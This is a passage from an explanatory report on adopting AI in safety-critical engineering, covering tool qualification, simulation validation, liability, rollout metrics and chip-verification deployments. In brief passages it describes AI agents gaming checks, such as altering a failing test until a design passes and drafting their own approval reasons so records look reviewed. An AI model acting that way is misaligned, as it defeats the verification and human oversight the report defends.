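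The sample-size calculation also applies here. If reviewers find 20 planted faults out of 20, the firm can be 95% confident only that they miss less than about 14% of such faults. To bring that figure below 5%, they would have to find 59 in a row. A small team may need a year to collect that many, and the result does not measure how well reviewers find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The firm must also keep a register of the planted faults and block the release of any draft that still contains one.

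The case for seeding rests on this reasoning and on general research into reliance. None of the studies described here tested seeding in engineering reviews, so a firm that adopts it should check whether its reviewers get better at finding real faults or only at recognising planted ones.

One of Tan's conditions for human approval is that the approver records why they accepted the work and what evidence they consulted. The record must also identify the AI's contribution. This mainly helps the people who come later. If a flange cracks, they can find out whether the approver checked the vibration load or never considered it. The software survey supports the idea indirectly, though those reviewers lacked the reasons behind the code, not a record of their own reasons.

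A written reason can reveal a belief that a signature alone would not show. In the drone experiment, one student ruled out three asymmetrical drones, believing that symmetry has a large effect on hover time. The simulator had already calculated the hover time of every drone, so a colleague who read that reason could have checked it in a minute.

A reviewer's reason for approving a report has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong, such as "peak stress at the clamp agrees with my hand calculation to within 10%" rather than "Reviewed, no issues." The reviewer also has to write it. If the AI model that drafted the report also drafts the reasons for approving it, the record will look complete even if nobody has read the report.

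## Standards, certification and professional responsibility

An aviation authority may ask for an engineer's written reasons for accepting a stress report before it certifies the aircraft, and a court may ask for them after an accident. The rules they apply depend largely on where the AI is.

Long-established rules on software tools cover AI used in design, while newer rules, many of them still drafts, cover AI built into the product. If a language model writes the software for the controller of the pump that the bracket holds, the AI is used only in design, and the finished controller contains only ordinary code. A neural network in the controller that predicts when the pump will overheat is part of the product and runs on the aircraft.

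### When an aviation tool needs qualification

Aviation authorities judge airborne software largely against DO-178C, an industry standard with objectives for planning, writing and testing it. A companion standard, DO-330, covers qualification of the tools a team uses. The US regulator's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) recognises both as an acceptable way to comply, though not the only one. The standards apply to software, so they don't govern a CAD program used to design a bracket, but they set out the logic of tool qualification clearly.

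*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains when a team has to qualify a tool under airborne software standards. The Forum is a user group for those standards, and its paper is informational, not official guidance. A team must qualify a tool that it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate a process in the standard if it does not verify the tool's output. Safety-critical projects typically use an unqualified compiler, for example, because the team tests the compiled program anyway. Qualification applies only to a specific airborne system, so a team that buys a vendor's package of evidence must still show that the evidence fits its own use.

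If a tool does need qualification, the level depends on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the software is. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of level D software would have only minor effects. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells test tools, sets out the tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
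|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also drops other work because of the tool's results | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the team drops no other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool must meet only 14. At TQL-5, the team treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was developed. Most tools are at this level, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

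Suppose the pump controller is level A and a language model writes its source code. The team could use that code in three ways:

| What the team does with the code | What it has to qualify | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers review all of it against the design, then test it | Nothing | 0 |
| A checking program replaces the engineers' review, and the team still tests the code | The checking program, at TQL-5 | 14 |
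| Nobody checks it against the design | The language model, at TQL-1 | 76 |

Unless the team fully reviews the code a model writes, as it would a new employee's, it would need evidence of how the supplier specified, designed and verified the model. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of learned weights back to written requirements, so it is hard to see how a team could qualify such a model at TQL-1 today.

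The checking program, which again serves as the automatic gate, can miss an error but can't put one into the code, so it needs far less evidence than the generator. DO-330's frequently asked questions include one on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The number of objectives is only a rough guide to effort, though, and the program has to cover everything the review would have covered. For example, a program that checks whether variables stay within range can't replace a review of the controller's logic. If the team also used the program's results to justify skipping other checks, the level would rise to TQL-4.

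That difference matters if AI also wrote the checking program, as it did in Philipp's project. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that tools used to build or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 need qualification if nobody verifies their output. This requirement doesn't apply at TQL-5. A team would still be wise to test an AI-written checking program with planted faults, because meeting the 14 TQL-5 objectives, which treat the tool as a black box, may not reveal a check that never runs.

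European regulators want to apply the same principle to AI tools more widely. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, states that tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". If someone relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is EASA's position, not yet a rule. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, lists AI-based tools as a separate piece of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the agency's general AI rulemaking.

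### The road-vehicle version

Carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Part 8 covers confidence in software tools, which a firm assesses separately for each use of a tool. The firm first rates the tool's impact, meaning whether a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or let one go unnoticed. It then rates its confidence in preventing or detecting the malfunction as high, medium or low.

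The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A tool is at TCL1 if it cannot affect safety or if the firm is highly confident of catching its errors. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a tool that can affect safety, medium confidence gives TCL2 and low confidence gives TCL3.

For example, an AI model might write the tests for emergency braking software. The model can't change the software, but it has a safety impact because a missing test could let a fault through. Suppose an engineer compares every test with its requirement, a separate program confirms that the tests exercise every branch of the code, and the team plants faults in the software to see whether the tests find them. The firm can then argue for high confidence that errors in the tests would be caught, and so for TCL1. If the firm instead runs the tests unchecked on the test bench and releases the software when it passes,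 the model is at TCL3. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard then highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard, and gives less weight to a long record of successful use.

Checking an AI tool's output reduces the qualification the tool needs under both schemes, but ISO 26262 leaves more to judgement. A firm can count checks from anywhere in its process and claim partial credit for a check that catches most errors. That suits engineering practice, but an optimistic firm could overrate its checks and assign the tool TCL1 when it shouldn't.

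The draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix about classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. This standard may matter more to design teams than any other AI standard in preparation.

### What makes a simulation credible

A qualified tool can still produce a misleading stress value, because tool qualification doesn't establish that a simulation represents the real part. Tan distinguishes between repeatability, validation and formal qualification. Fixing a solver's versions and settings makes its results repeatable but doesn't validate them, and evidence of validation is not in itself formal qualification.

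For structural simulations, engineers can turn to V&V 10, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computational solid mechanics. Its approach is roughly as follows:

1. The analyst states what the simulation is for and how accurate it needs to be, before seeing any results.
2. Someone checks that the software solves its equations correctly, for instance on problems with known answers.
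3. The analyst estimates the numerical error in this particular calculation, usually by refining the mesh. Tan's wing spar got stuck here, because the flange stress had not converged.
4. The team compares predictions with physical tests, allowing for uncertainty in both. For a complicated product it works upwards from material samples to single parts and then assemblies.

The conclusion holds only for the stated use. A bracket model validated under steady loads tells an engineer little about vibration.

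All of this applies when an agent sets up the simulation. It fits less well when a surrogate model replaces the solver, because the surrogate has no mesh to refine and may not solve any physical equations. Comparing the surrogate with the solver only shows how closely it matches the solver. The errors in Lee and colleagues' tailgate surrogate, for example, were differences between two computer models, and the surrogate's error against a real tailgate could be larger or smaller.

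Guidance for machine-learning models is scattered. Cunha and colleagues recommend testing such models under realistic operating conditions, with disturbed inputs and on cases outside the training data, and checking that the results obey known physics. They also recommend estimating the uncertainty of each prediction. One method they mention, conformal prediction, uses errors on past cases to put a range around a new prediction. The range can be misleading if the new design differs from past ones, as firms often intend. EASA has funded research on how to show that training data are representative and that a model generalises, mainly for aircraft systems. ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70.

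None of this is an established test that a surrogate must pass before it replaces a final stress analysis. Until one exists, it is safer to confirm the chosen design with the full simulation, as the tailgate team did. An error in the surrogate may still cause the firm to miss a better design, but the firm doesn't rely on the surrogate's stress prediction to release the design.

### Rules for AI inside the aircraft

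The main aviation standard for machine learning is late. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At about that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but by that month ELISA gave the planned date as the end of 2026. Tan also describes the standard as still a draft.

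EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as covering AI embedded in aerial vehicles and ground equipment, so its publication won't give design teams a way to qualify their AI assistants. The road-vehicle counterpart, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in 2024 and also concerns AI in the vehicle.

EASA has made more progress with guidance than with rules. Its March 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that may have no person present. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

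EASA's rulemaking began in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow later. It also reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. The first proposal therefore doesn't cover a language model that writes code for a pump controller, both because the model is generative and because EASA is dealing with tools separately.

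### Does the EU AI Act reach design tools?

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, a category that mostly excludes engineering tools. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also qualify if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring people or operating critical infrastructure. A model that drafts a bracket or writes test cases is not a component of the finished aircraft, and product design is not on the list. Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, regardless of how their customers use the models.

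The EU AI Act applies to AI on board an aircraft mainly through aviation law. EASA explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and it describes its proposal NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An aircraft maker will therefore encounter those requirements mostly as EASA specifications.

Whether software is classified as a tool or as part of the product depends on how it is used. If a firm trains a surrogate model to predict stress in an aircraft bracket and uses it only in the design office, the model is a tool. If the firm later installs the model on the aircraft to decide when the bracket needs replacing, it becomes part of the product and needs a new assessment.

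### The engineer who signs

Standards specify the evidence a firm needs, but a person usually signs for the result. *Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, August 2026) examines how AI affects that person's responsibility. The institute is the research arm of a US trade association for engineering companies, and its report draws on 21 interviews with engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultants, licensing officials, and legal and insurance specialists.

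The interviewees agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. US engineers have a duty to meet the standard of care, which doesn't require perfection but broadly means the skill and care that competent engineers would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Legal and insurance specialists said that an AI mistake creates liability when it influences an engineering decision without appropriate review. One public client said they care whether the answer is right.

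Suppose an AI draft of the bracket's stress report leaves out the vibration load and the bracket cracks. A court would probably ask whether a competent engineer would have noticed the omission. An engineer who had listed the loads independently and estimated the stress by hand could at least show how they reviewed the draft, which would be a stronger defence than a signature alone.

Interviewees wanted firms to be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed its output and which assumptions they accepted or rejected. They generally didn't think firms needed to record every exchange with a model. Some clients are adding contract terms on acceptable AI use, disclosure and confidentiality, so the required record may differ between projects.

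The standard of care may also change. As more firms use AI to look for errors, a court could ask why an engineer did not. A firm that bans AI would then also face some risk, though the report presents this as a possibility and doesn't cite a case.

Licensing officials added the stricter condition that the engineer must remain in "responsible charge", which US licensing laws generally take to mean direct control and personal supervision of the work. According to the ACEC Research Institute, this requires the engineer to be involved throughout, rather than only reading the final document, and to know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently.

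This condition fits some of Tan's arrangements better than others. An engineer who approves an AI draft after a real review can meet it. An automatic gate may also meet it if the engineer approved the gate's conditions and understands what they leave out. Sampled acceptance looks much harder to defend for a document that needs an engineer's seal, because the firm releases some drafts that no engineer has read. The interviews don't settle this, so a firm should ask its licensing board before trying sampled acceptance.

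The report's researchers chose interviewees for their experience and say that agreement among them does not measure opinion across the profession. The licensing views come from individual officials, not from a board's published ruling. Some boards may have little guidance to offer yet. Cunha and colleagues, for example, are still calling on Brazil's professional councils, CREA and CONFEA, to help develop guidelines and codes of conduct for AI.

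The study also covers bridges and water plants more than manufactured parts. Most US states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence, so the engineer who releases a pump bracket may have no licence to lose. The manufacturer can still be liable, because product liability depends mainly on whether the part was defective, regardless of who or what designed it.

### A model that changes with every release

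Many of the people quoted above think the existing rules are enough. The rules concern what a team relies on rather than how a tool works internally, so a team that checks everything can use any tool. The classification society that approved the floating foundation's concept also worked from drawings and calculations.

Others argue, with some justification, that the rules are written for tools that behave the same way every time. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Cunha and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour can depend on its training data, updates and operating conditions, and conclude that certification can't rest on traditional software verification alone.

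Suppose the supplier of the pump controller's code generator releases a new model every three months. If engineers review and test all the code, a new release doesn't require them to qualify the generator. The same goes for the gate, because the checking program hasn't changed.

If the team relies on an AI tool's code without checking it, each new release counts as a change to the tool. The FAA circular calls for an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. Engineers can trace a change in conventional software to the functions it affects and retest those, but they can't do this with new neural network weights. The team would therefore have to requalify the tool from the beginning four times a year.

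The team could freeze one version by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. If it also fixed the software and settings, it could make the output repeatable. But a frozen model can make the same mistake every time, and the team would still lack the evidence it needs for TQL-1. The team would also miss out on better models.

The braking tests are less clear-cut. The firm claimed TCL1 partly because it knew what mistakes the old model made, such as leaving out tests at the edge of the speed range. A new model might include those tests but specify the wrong expected results, and reviewers looking for missing tests could overlook the error. The firm should therefore repeat its planted-fault trial with each model release before keeping the rating.

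The existing rules work well with a changing model as long as the checks are good, and they make it very hard to use a model without checks, which seems right for high-consequence work. They are weaker in what they accept as a check. Under DO-178C, an engineer's review can count as verification even if nobody measures how many faults the reviewer finds, so a firm whose reviewers are overloaded with AI-written code can still record that somebody reviewed every line. The ACEC Research Institute also expects errors to become subtler as models improve, which would make those reviews harder. To find out whether the checks still work, an authority would learn more from reviewers' results on planted faults than from the model's version number.

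## Moving from pilot to production and measuring the value

Once AI output goes into real products, a firm has to track several things, including how well reviewers catch planted faults. A successful pilot is weak evidence of what will happen in production, because pilots often use tidy jobs and enthusiastic volunteers, and nobody counts the hours those volunteers spend getting a usable answer from the tool.

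### Five steps from pilot to production

The bracket team could introduce AI like this:

1. Measure the present process. For a few months, the team records how long each redesign takes from request to approved bracket, how many hours each person spends on it and which faults turn up later. Otherwise it will end up comparing the AI process with people's memories of the old one.
2. Run AI alongside that process without using its output. A designer models each bracket as usual while the AI system works from the same inputs, and the gate checks both models. The designer doesn't see the AI's version until they have finished their own.
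3. Admit AI output for low-consequence work first, such as brackets that hold instruments on a ground test rig.
4. Widen its use when the results meet conditions that the team wrote down in advance. The team changes one thing at a time, such as the family of parts, the consequences of a fault or the amount of review.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the AI model, the software around it or the engineering tools change.

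The parallel run can expose missing information as well as bad modelling. If the AI keeps putting the flange on the wrong side, the designer may be using information from a phone call that nobody recorded. But running both processes costs more, and a parallel run can't show how people will behave once the AI's work is used, because an engineer who knows that the AI's design model will be thrown away has little reason to rely on it too much. The team can first observe over-reliance in step 3, when a mistake would only bend a bracket on a test rig.

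The early work should resemble the later work in everything except its consequences, including the vibration the brackets have to survive. Before expanding the tool's use, the team might require 59 consecutive accepted rig brackets without a fault, which is enough to support a 5% limit on the error rate. The team should also decide in advance what would send the work back a step, because people will be reluctant to go back after a year of good results.

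The fallback needs attention too. If designers stop modelling brackets by hand, whoever takes over a rejected job may be slower and make more mistakes than the designers the team measured in step 1.

### What to record

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, proposes judging AI in chip design by the time to an accepted change. The clock stops when a responsible reviewer can accept the change under the original requirements, not when the engineer receives a draft. The same measure would suit brackets, alongside some others:

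| Record | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to an accepted artefact | Calendar days from request to acceptance | Looks shorter if the team leaves out jobs that went to the fallback |
| Acceptance rate | Share of AI artefacts accepted, with first attempts shown separately | Rises if people send only easy jobs or someone loosens the gate |
| Review hours | All time spent checking, including failed drafts and reworded requests | Falls if reviewers become careless |
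| Rework | Hours spent changing an artefact after acceptance | Includes ordinary requirement changes unless the team separates them |
| Escaped defects | Faults found after acceptance, and the stage at which someone found them | Recent work looks better because its faults haven't surfaced yet |

If a manager rewards low review hours, reviewers will spend fewer hours on review, so the team should read review hours together with the number of planted faults found. If hours fall and reviewers still find as many planted faults, the process has probably improved. If both fall, the reviewers are probably checking less.

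Escaped defects matter most and take longest to measure. If 2% of brackets had a late fault under the old process and AI changed nothing, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no late faults in the next 50 brackets (0.98^50), so a first year without late faults may be luck.

### Which evidence survives an update

Rerunning every test after every small change would be safe but expensive. Wang's term for how much earlier evidence a change invalidates is "revalidation locality", and the paper describes a method for working it out. The team draws a graph with an arrow from each input to everything that depends on it. When some inputs change, every result that the arrows lead to from those inputs is out of date:

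*I*(Δ) = all items reachable from any changed item in Δ.

For the bracket team, the graph might give these answers:

| What changes | What the team has to retest or redo | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Acceptance rate, calibrated error rates, reviewers' record on planted faults | Tests of the gate, brackets already accepted |
| The CAD software | Tests of the gate, and whether stored models still rebuild | Material data, physical test results |
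| The solver | Comparisons with known answers, stress results for unreleased designs | Geometry checks |
| The pump's weight | Loads, stress results, approval of the bracket | Hole positions, if the bolt pattern is the same |

A model update affects forecasts about future work, such as how often drafts will pass and what kinds of mistakes they will contain, but it doesn't require reopening old work.

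The size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. In Wang's example, a one-line change to a signal that feeds many parts of a chip can upset the timing across a large area, while a long rewrite may leave the behaviour intact. The method fails if the graph is incomplete. If the solver reads material strengths from a shared file that the graph omits, someone can edit the file and every stress result will still look current. Wang accepts that some changes require rerunning nearly everything. The paper is a proposal with invented examples, so we don't know how much testing the method would save on a real chip or bracket.

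To retest a model, the team needs a stored set of past jobs, including some awkward ones, with known right answers. The team should compare the old and new models job by job. Even if each gets 85 of 100 jobs right, the new model may have failed seven that the old one got right, and those seven could all involve thin flanges. Each job needs several runs because a model can answer differently each time. The team should also add recent jobs to the set, because it will gradually tune its instructions to the old ones.

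Changes to those instructions, to the documents the model can search and to the agent software all count as updates. The old version should stay in use until the new one passes. Keeping the old version of a hosted model depends on the supplier, so the contract should guarantee a period when both versions are available.

### How chip designers check generated code

Chip design is the best place to see whether AI works in production, because a digital chip's design is already code and engineers have spent decades building programs to check it. This register-transfer level (RTL) code describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. Mistakes that reach the factory are very expensive. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial et al., 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip.

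Engineers now use AI to write assertions and testbenches, two kinds of code that check a design. An assertion states a condition that the design must always satisfy, such as "every request receives a grant within four clock cycles". A testbench feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the correct ones.

Chen, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Formal*, a tutorial by engineers from the design-software company Synopsys, NVIDIA and Google, describe a tool that writes assertions. A typical assertion passes through these stages:

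1. The AI model receives the RTL code, a specification or test plan, and similar assertions from the company's own database.
2. Software checks the syntax and returns any errors for the model to fix. An agent mode also tries to correct assertions that could never fail.
3. A formal verification tool, which reasons about all the behaviour the design allows, tries to prove the assertion. It either succeeds, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.
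4. If there is a counterexample, an engineer works out whether the design or the assertion is wrong.
5. An engineer reviews the assertions, and the best ones go into the database as examples.

A simulator runs the generated testbenches, and coverage tools record which parts of the design the tests exercised. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, reports the same arrangement in early industrial use. AI assistants propose assertions, test code and scripts. Existing simulators and formal tools run them, and a person signs them off.

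An assertion that passes the tools may still be useless. Suppose the model writes, "If a request arrives during reset, the chip grants it in the next cycle." If requests never arrive during reset, the formal tool will prove this assertion, but the assertion will never catch a bug. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark for generated assertions, warns that correct syntax and a successful proof don't rule out such trivial or weak assertions.

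AI-generated test code can compile without testing anything. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, describes an experiment in which a commercial language model wrote a 25-file testbench for a bridge between two parts of a chip. An automatic repair loop fixed 37 compile errors in four rounds, and everything then compiled. In simulation, however, the testbench made no checks, stopped sending data after ten transactions and hung. A team can catch this by planting a bug in the design and checking whether the testbench finds it.

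An agent that writes both the design and the test can make the same mistake in both, or keep changing a failing test until the design passes. Wang addresses this by treating any change to an accepted test as a change to the specification, which somebody else has to approve.

### What chip companies have measured

The most informative deployment figures are NVIDIA's, in the tutorial by Chen and colleagues. When a formal tool cannot prove a difficult assertion, an engineer can help it by supplying simpler facts about the design, called helper assertions. NVIDIA worked with Synopsys on an agent that writes these, and tried it on three assertions that the formal tool had failed to prove in 10 to 12 hours. The cycles in the table are the clock ticks for which the tool had ruled out a violation.

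| Assertion | No helpers | First set of helpers | Larger set of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 cycles in 12 hours | 44 cycles in 2 hours | Proved in about 2 minutes |
| 2 | 30 cycles in 10 hours | 35 cycles in 4 hours | 40 cycles in 4 hours |
| 3 | 37 cycles in 12 hours | 38 cycles in 4 hours | 47 cycles in 4 hours |

Having an AI agent write helpers for a formal tool is about as safe as AI use gets in high-consequence work. The tool must prove each helper before relying on it, so a wrong helper wastes computer time but can't make a false assertion look true. About half the agent's helpers were unusable, and they did no harm.

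The first assertion had run for 12 hours without a proof and was then proved in two minutes, at least 360 times faster. But NVIDIA finished only one proof out of three, and its engineers say the method still has to scale better. According to the same presentation, formal verification engineers spend 8% of their time getting stuck proofs to finish, and most of the 12 hours was computer time, not engineers' time. Synopsys found that retrieving good examples improved its tool's assertions, but on a highly complex design the tool had trouble identifying what the engineers wanted to verify.

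Vendors' announcements contain bigger numbers and less detail. In February 2026, Cadence, which sells chip-design software, announced an agent for design and verification and claimed productivity gains of "up to 10X". It listed Altera, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent among the companies in early deployment. Altera said the agent had cut verification effort about tenfold "in some areas". Tenstorrent reported that, in a three-month evaluation, the agent had cut verification time by up to a factor of four on three blocks of a chip. Qualcomm also described an evaluation and said it looked forward to the productivity gains, which suggests it had not yet measured any.

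A later Cadence claim is a forecast that NVIDIA's engineers "will use" agents to make validation more than 40 times faster, according to PCIM News' *Cadence unveils industry’s first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*. Synopsys has reported a speed-up of up to 50 times on a different task. Wang argues that nobody can compare or combine such figures, because each vendor chose its own task, baseline and acceptance standard, and none measured the time to deliver a whole chip.

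These accounts show that large companies use AI on real chip designs and still rely on their existing checkers to accept or reject the results. Tschand and colleagues conclude from the literature that adoption follows verification infrastructure rather than model ability. That fits the chip industry's early adoption of AI, but chip companies also employ many programmers and work mostly in code, which language models handle well. Either fact would speed up adoption even if the checkers were poor.

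### What troubled heavy users at Intel

Engineers also worry less about accuracy when they have good checkers. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten hardware and seven software engineers at Intel who used its internal chatbots heavily. The researchers expected accuracy to be the main concern. Seven of the 17 engineers had opinions about it, but none of them saw it as a reason to avoid the tools, because code review, unit tests and chip validation already catch mistakes from any source.

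Eleven of the 17 engineers said the tools misused the documents they were given, for example by answering from the neighbouring cell of a table or from a footnote instead of the main text. Nine received answers that were too generic, six had problems with numerical operations, and only five mentioned hallucination. The study concludes that controlling the context, meaning the information and assumptions the model works from, was one of the largest challenges.

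The engineers' main remedy was to break the work into small pieces. One said a chatbot did "a really good job" with 10 to 20 lines of code but could go wrong with 100. Several also used small pieces to keep control of the overall design. They thought asking for a whole application was a mistake because their usual checks wouldn't work.

Newer models can handle far more than 20 lines, so some of these complaints are probably out of date. But no model can follow a team's conventions unless someone supplies them. The interviews also show that a chip company's data are less machine-readable than the RTL code suggests, because much of the specification is still in tables and footnotes.

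All the researchers worked for Intel, and the chatbots were only about six months old. The study recruited only people who used chatbots a lot, so it left out engineers who had tried one and given up because it made mistakes. Eight of the 17 participants also doubted that a novice would notice wrong output, so their confidence in the checks depended partly on experienced people. Moss and colleagues argue that any productivity claim should count the time spent repairing requests and answers. The review hours in the bracket team's records therefore include time spent rewording requests.

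### Ceramic parts at Sandia

Outside chip design, most published figures are targets. Sandia National Laboratories is introducing AI to inspect ceramic components for nuclear weapons. Inspectors now examine finished parts through a microscope, and training an inspector takes one to two years. According to the laboratory's *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, the new process will scan the ceramic billets from which the parts are made, so that the laboratory can reject a bad billet before paying to machine it. For finished parts, software will highlight possible defects on a screen for an operator to check.

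*Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) gives more detail, drawing on an interview with the project's leader, Jesse Adamczyk. The system divides each image into small patches, compares them with learned patterns and flags any that look unusual, without using a large language model. Optical images show the surface, and acoustic images show cracks and voids inside. Operators see the raw image beside the flagged one and can confirm or overrule the software. If neither the operator nor the software can identify something, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review.

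The team wants to cut inspection time from up to an hour per part to minutes and raise recall, the share of real defects found, above 99%. It also expects to train operators in about a week. Adamczyk estimated that manual visual inspection is roughly 80% effective across industry. That figure doesn't measure Sandia's own inspectors, so it can't serve as the baseline in the first step of a rollout.

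Sandia expected to have the system running by early autumn 2026. Both accounts date from May, before the planned start, and contain no measured results. A 99% target will be hard to confirm for rare defects, some of which occur in one part in a thousand or fewer. Collecting 299 natural examples of a one-in-a-thousand defect would take about 300,000 parts. The team therefore makes its own defects, sometimes by hitting a part with a hammer or marking it. As with planted faults, these may be easier to spot than natural defects, such as cracks that form during firing.

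The order in which operators see the images also needs testing. The software puts the most suspicious images first, so an operator can reject a bad part immediately instead of finding its defect after 45 minutes. But to pass a part, the operator has to look at all the images, including those the software ranks as least suspicious. Adamczyk says that if the AI misses a defect, "the operator will catch it". Research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt this, and Sandia could test his claim by planting defects that the software fails to flag.

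Adamczyk also told Buntz that, years from now, Sandia might reconsider whether it needs a person in the loop. By then it will need records of how many defects the operators caught that the software had missed. If operators only confirm what the software highlights, they will look unnecessary in those records even if the software misses defects.

### A test vehicle built in a seventh of the time

NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, reports that developing its Aires Tide flight test vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Three national laboratories and a production site developed the vehicle with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May 2026, the agency dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah and called both tests successful.

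The flights are stronger evidence than a simulation because a real object had to survive them. They provide less support for the value of AI because the announcement does not separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which can by itself eliminate much of the tooling and many of the parts in a conventional design. The announcement also doesn't give the cost of either vehicle or identify the traditional project used for comparison. NNSA describes Aires Tide as a proof of concept, so the figures exclude much of the work that slows production, such as approving suppliers and showing that later vehicles match the first.

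### What vendor-funded surveys can show

Few deployments have been measured, so firms often turn to surveys to see what others are doing. Many of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. SimScale, which ran a survey in 2026, sells cloud-based simulation software. MIT Technology Review Insights, which surveyed 300 people, is the magazine's custom-publishing arm and produces reports with commercial partners.

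A result of 50% from 300 respondents has a margin of error of about six percentage points only if they are a random sample of engineers, and survey companies rarely have a list of all engineers to sample from. A vendor that recruits through its customers and mailing lists mostly reaches people already interested in its products, and a larger sample won't correct for that. Job titles also matter, because an executive who bought an AI tool and an engineer who stopped using it can both answer truthfully and give opposite impressions.

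A vendor also sponsors the chip industry's best-known survey, by the Wilson Research Group. In 2024, according to Wang, only 14% of the custom-chip projects surveyed produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt, and 75% were behind schedule. These figures help show how hard the work is, but they can't show whether design tools are getting better or worse, because the mix of projects, how complex they are and how ambitious their schedules are also change from year to year.

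A vendor-funded survey can still show which obstacles people name, how they describe them and how far their plans exceed their current use. A finding that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves more weight than one that helps the sponsor sell. A survey can't establish how many hours AI saves unless the respondents measured them, and a firm that skipped the first step of a rollout has no measurement to report.

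### Why faster drafting may not mean faster delivery

Suppose a bracket redesign takes 100 hours, including 40 hours of drafting. AI cuts the drafting to 10 hours but adds 12 hours of checking.

| Part of the job | Existing process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Added checking | 0 hours | 12 hours |
| Everything else | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 82 hours |

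Drafting is four times as fast, but the whole job takes only 18% less work. Even an instant draft would save no more than 28% of the work if checking still took 12 hours.

This assumes every draft passes. If a rejected draft uses its 22 hours and a designer then spends the full 40 hours doing the work by hand, the average job takes 82 + 40*p* hours, where *p* is the share of drafts rejected. With one draft in five rejected, the average is 90 hours and the saving falls to 10%. Above a rejection rate of 45%, the average job would take longer with AI than without it.

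Delivery also depends on who does those hours of work. Suppose one stress analyst does all the added checking and has 36 hours a week for it, enough to check three brackets. If the designers, now much faster, produce five, the queue grows by two brackets a week. Wang describes the same problem in chip design, where agents can generate more variants than the simulators, formal tools and engineers can check. The number of accepted changes can then fall while the number of drafts rises.

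In the largest study of this effect, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed at each stage of production.

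Adopting all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%. The gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741%, requests to merge changes by 65%, and releases by 20%.

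Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents can't release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a better figure to compare with the 30%, though the gap is still very large.

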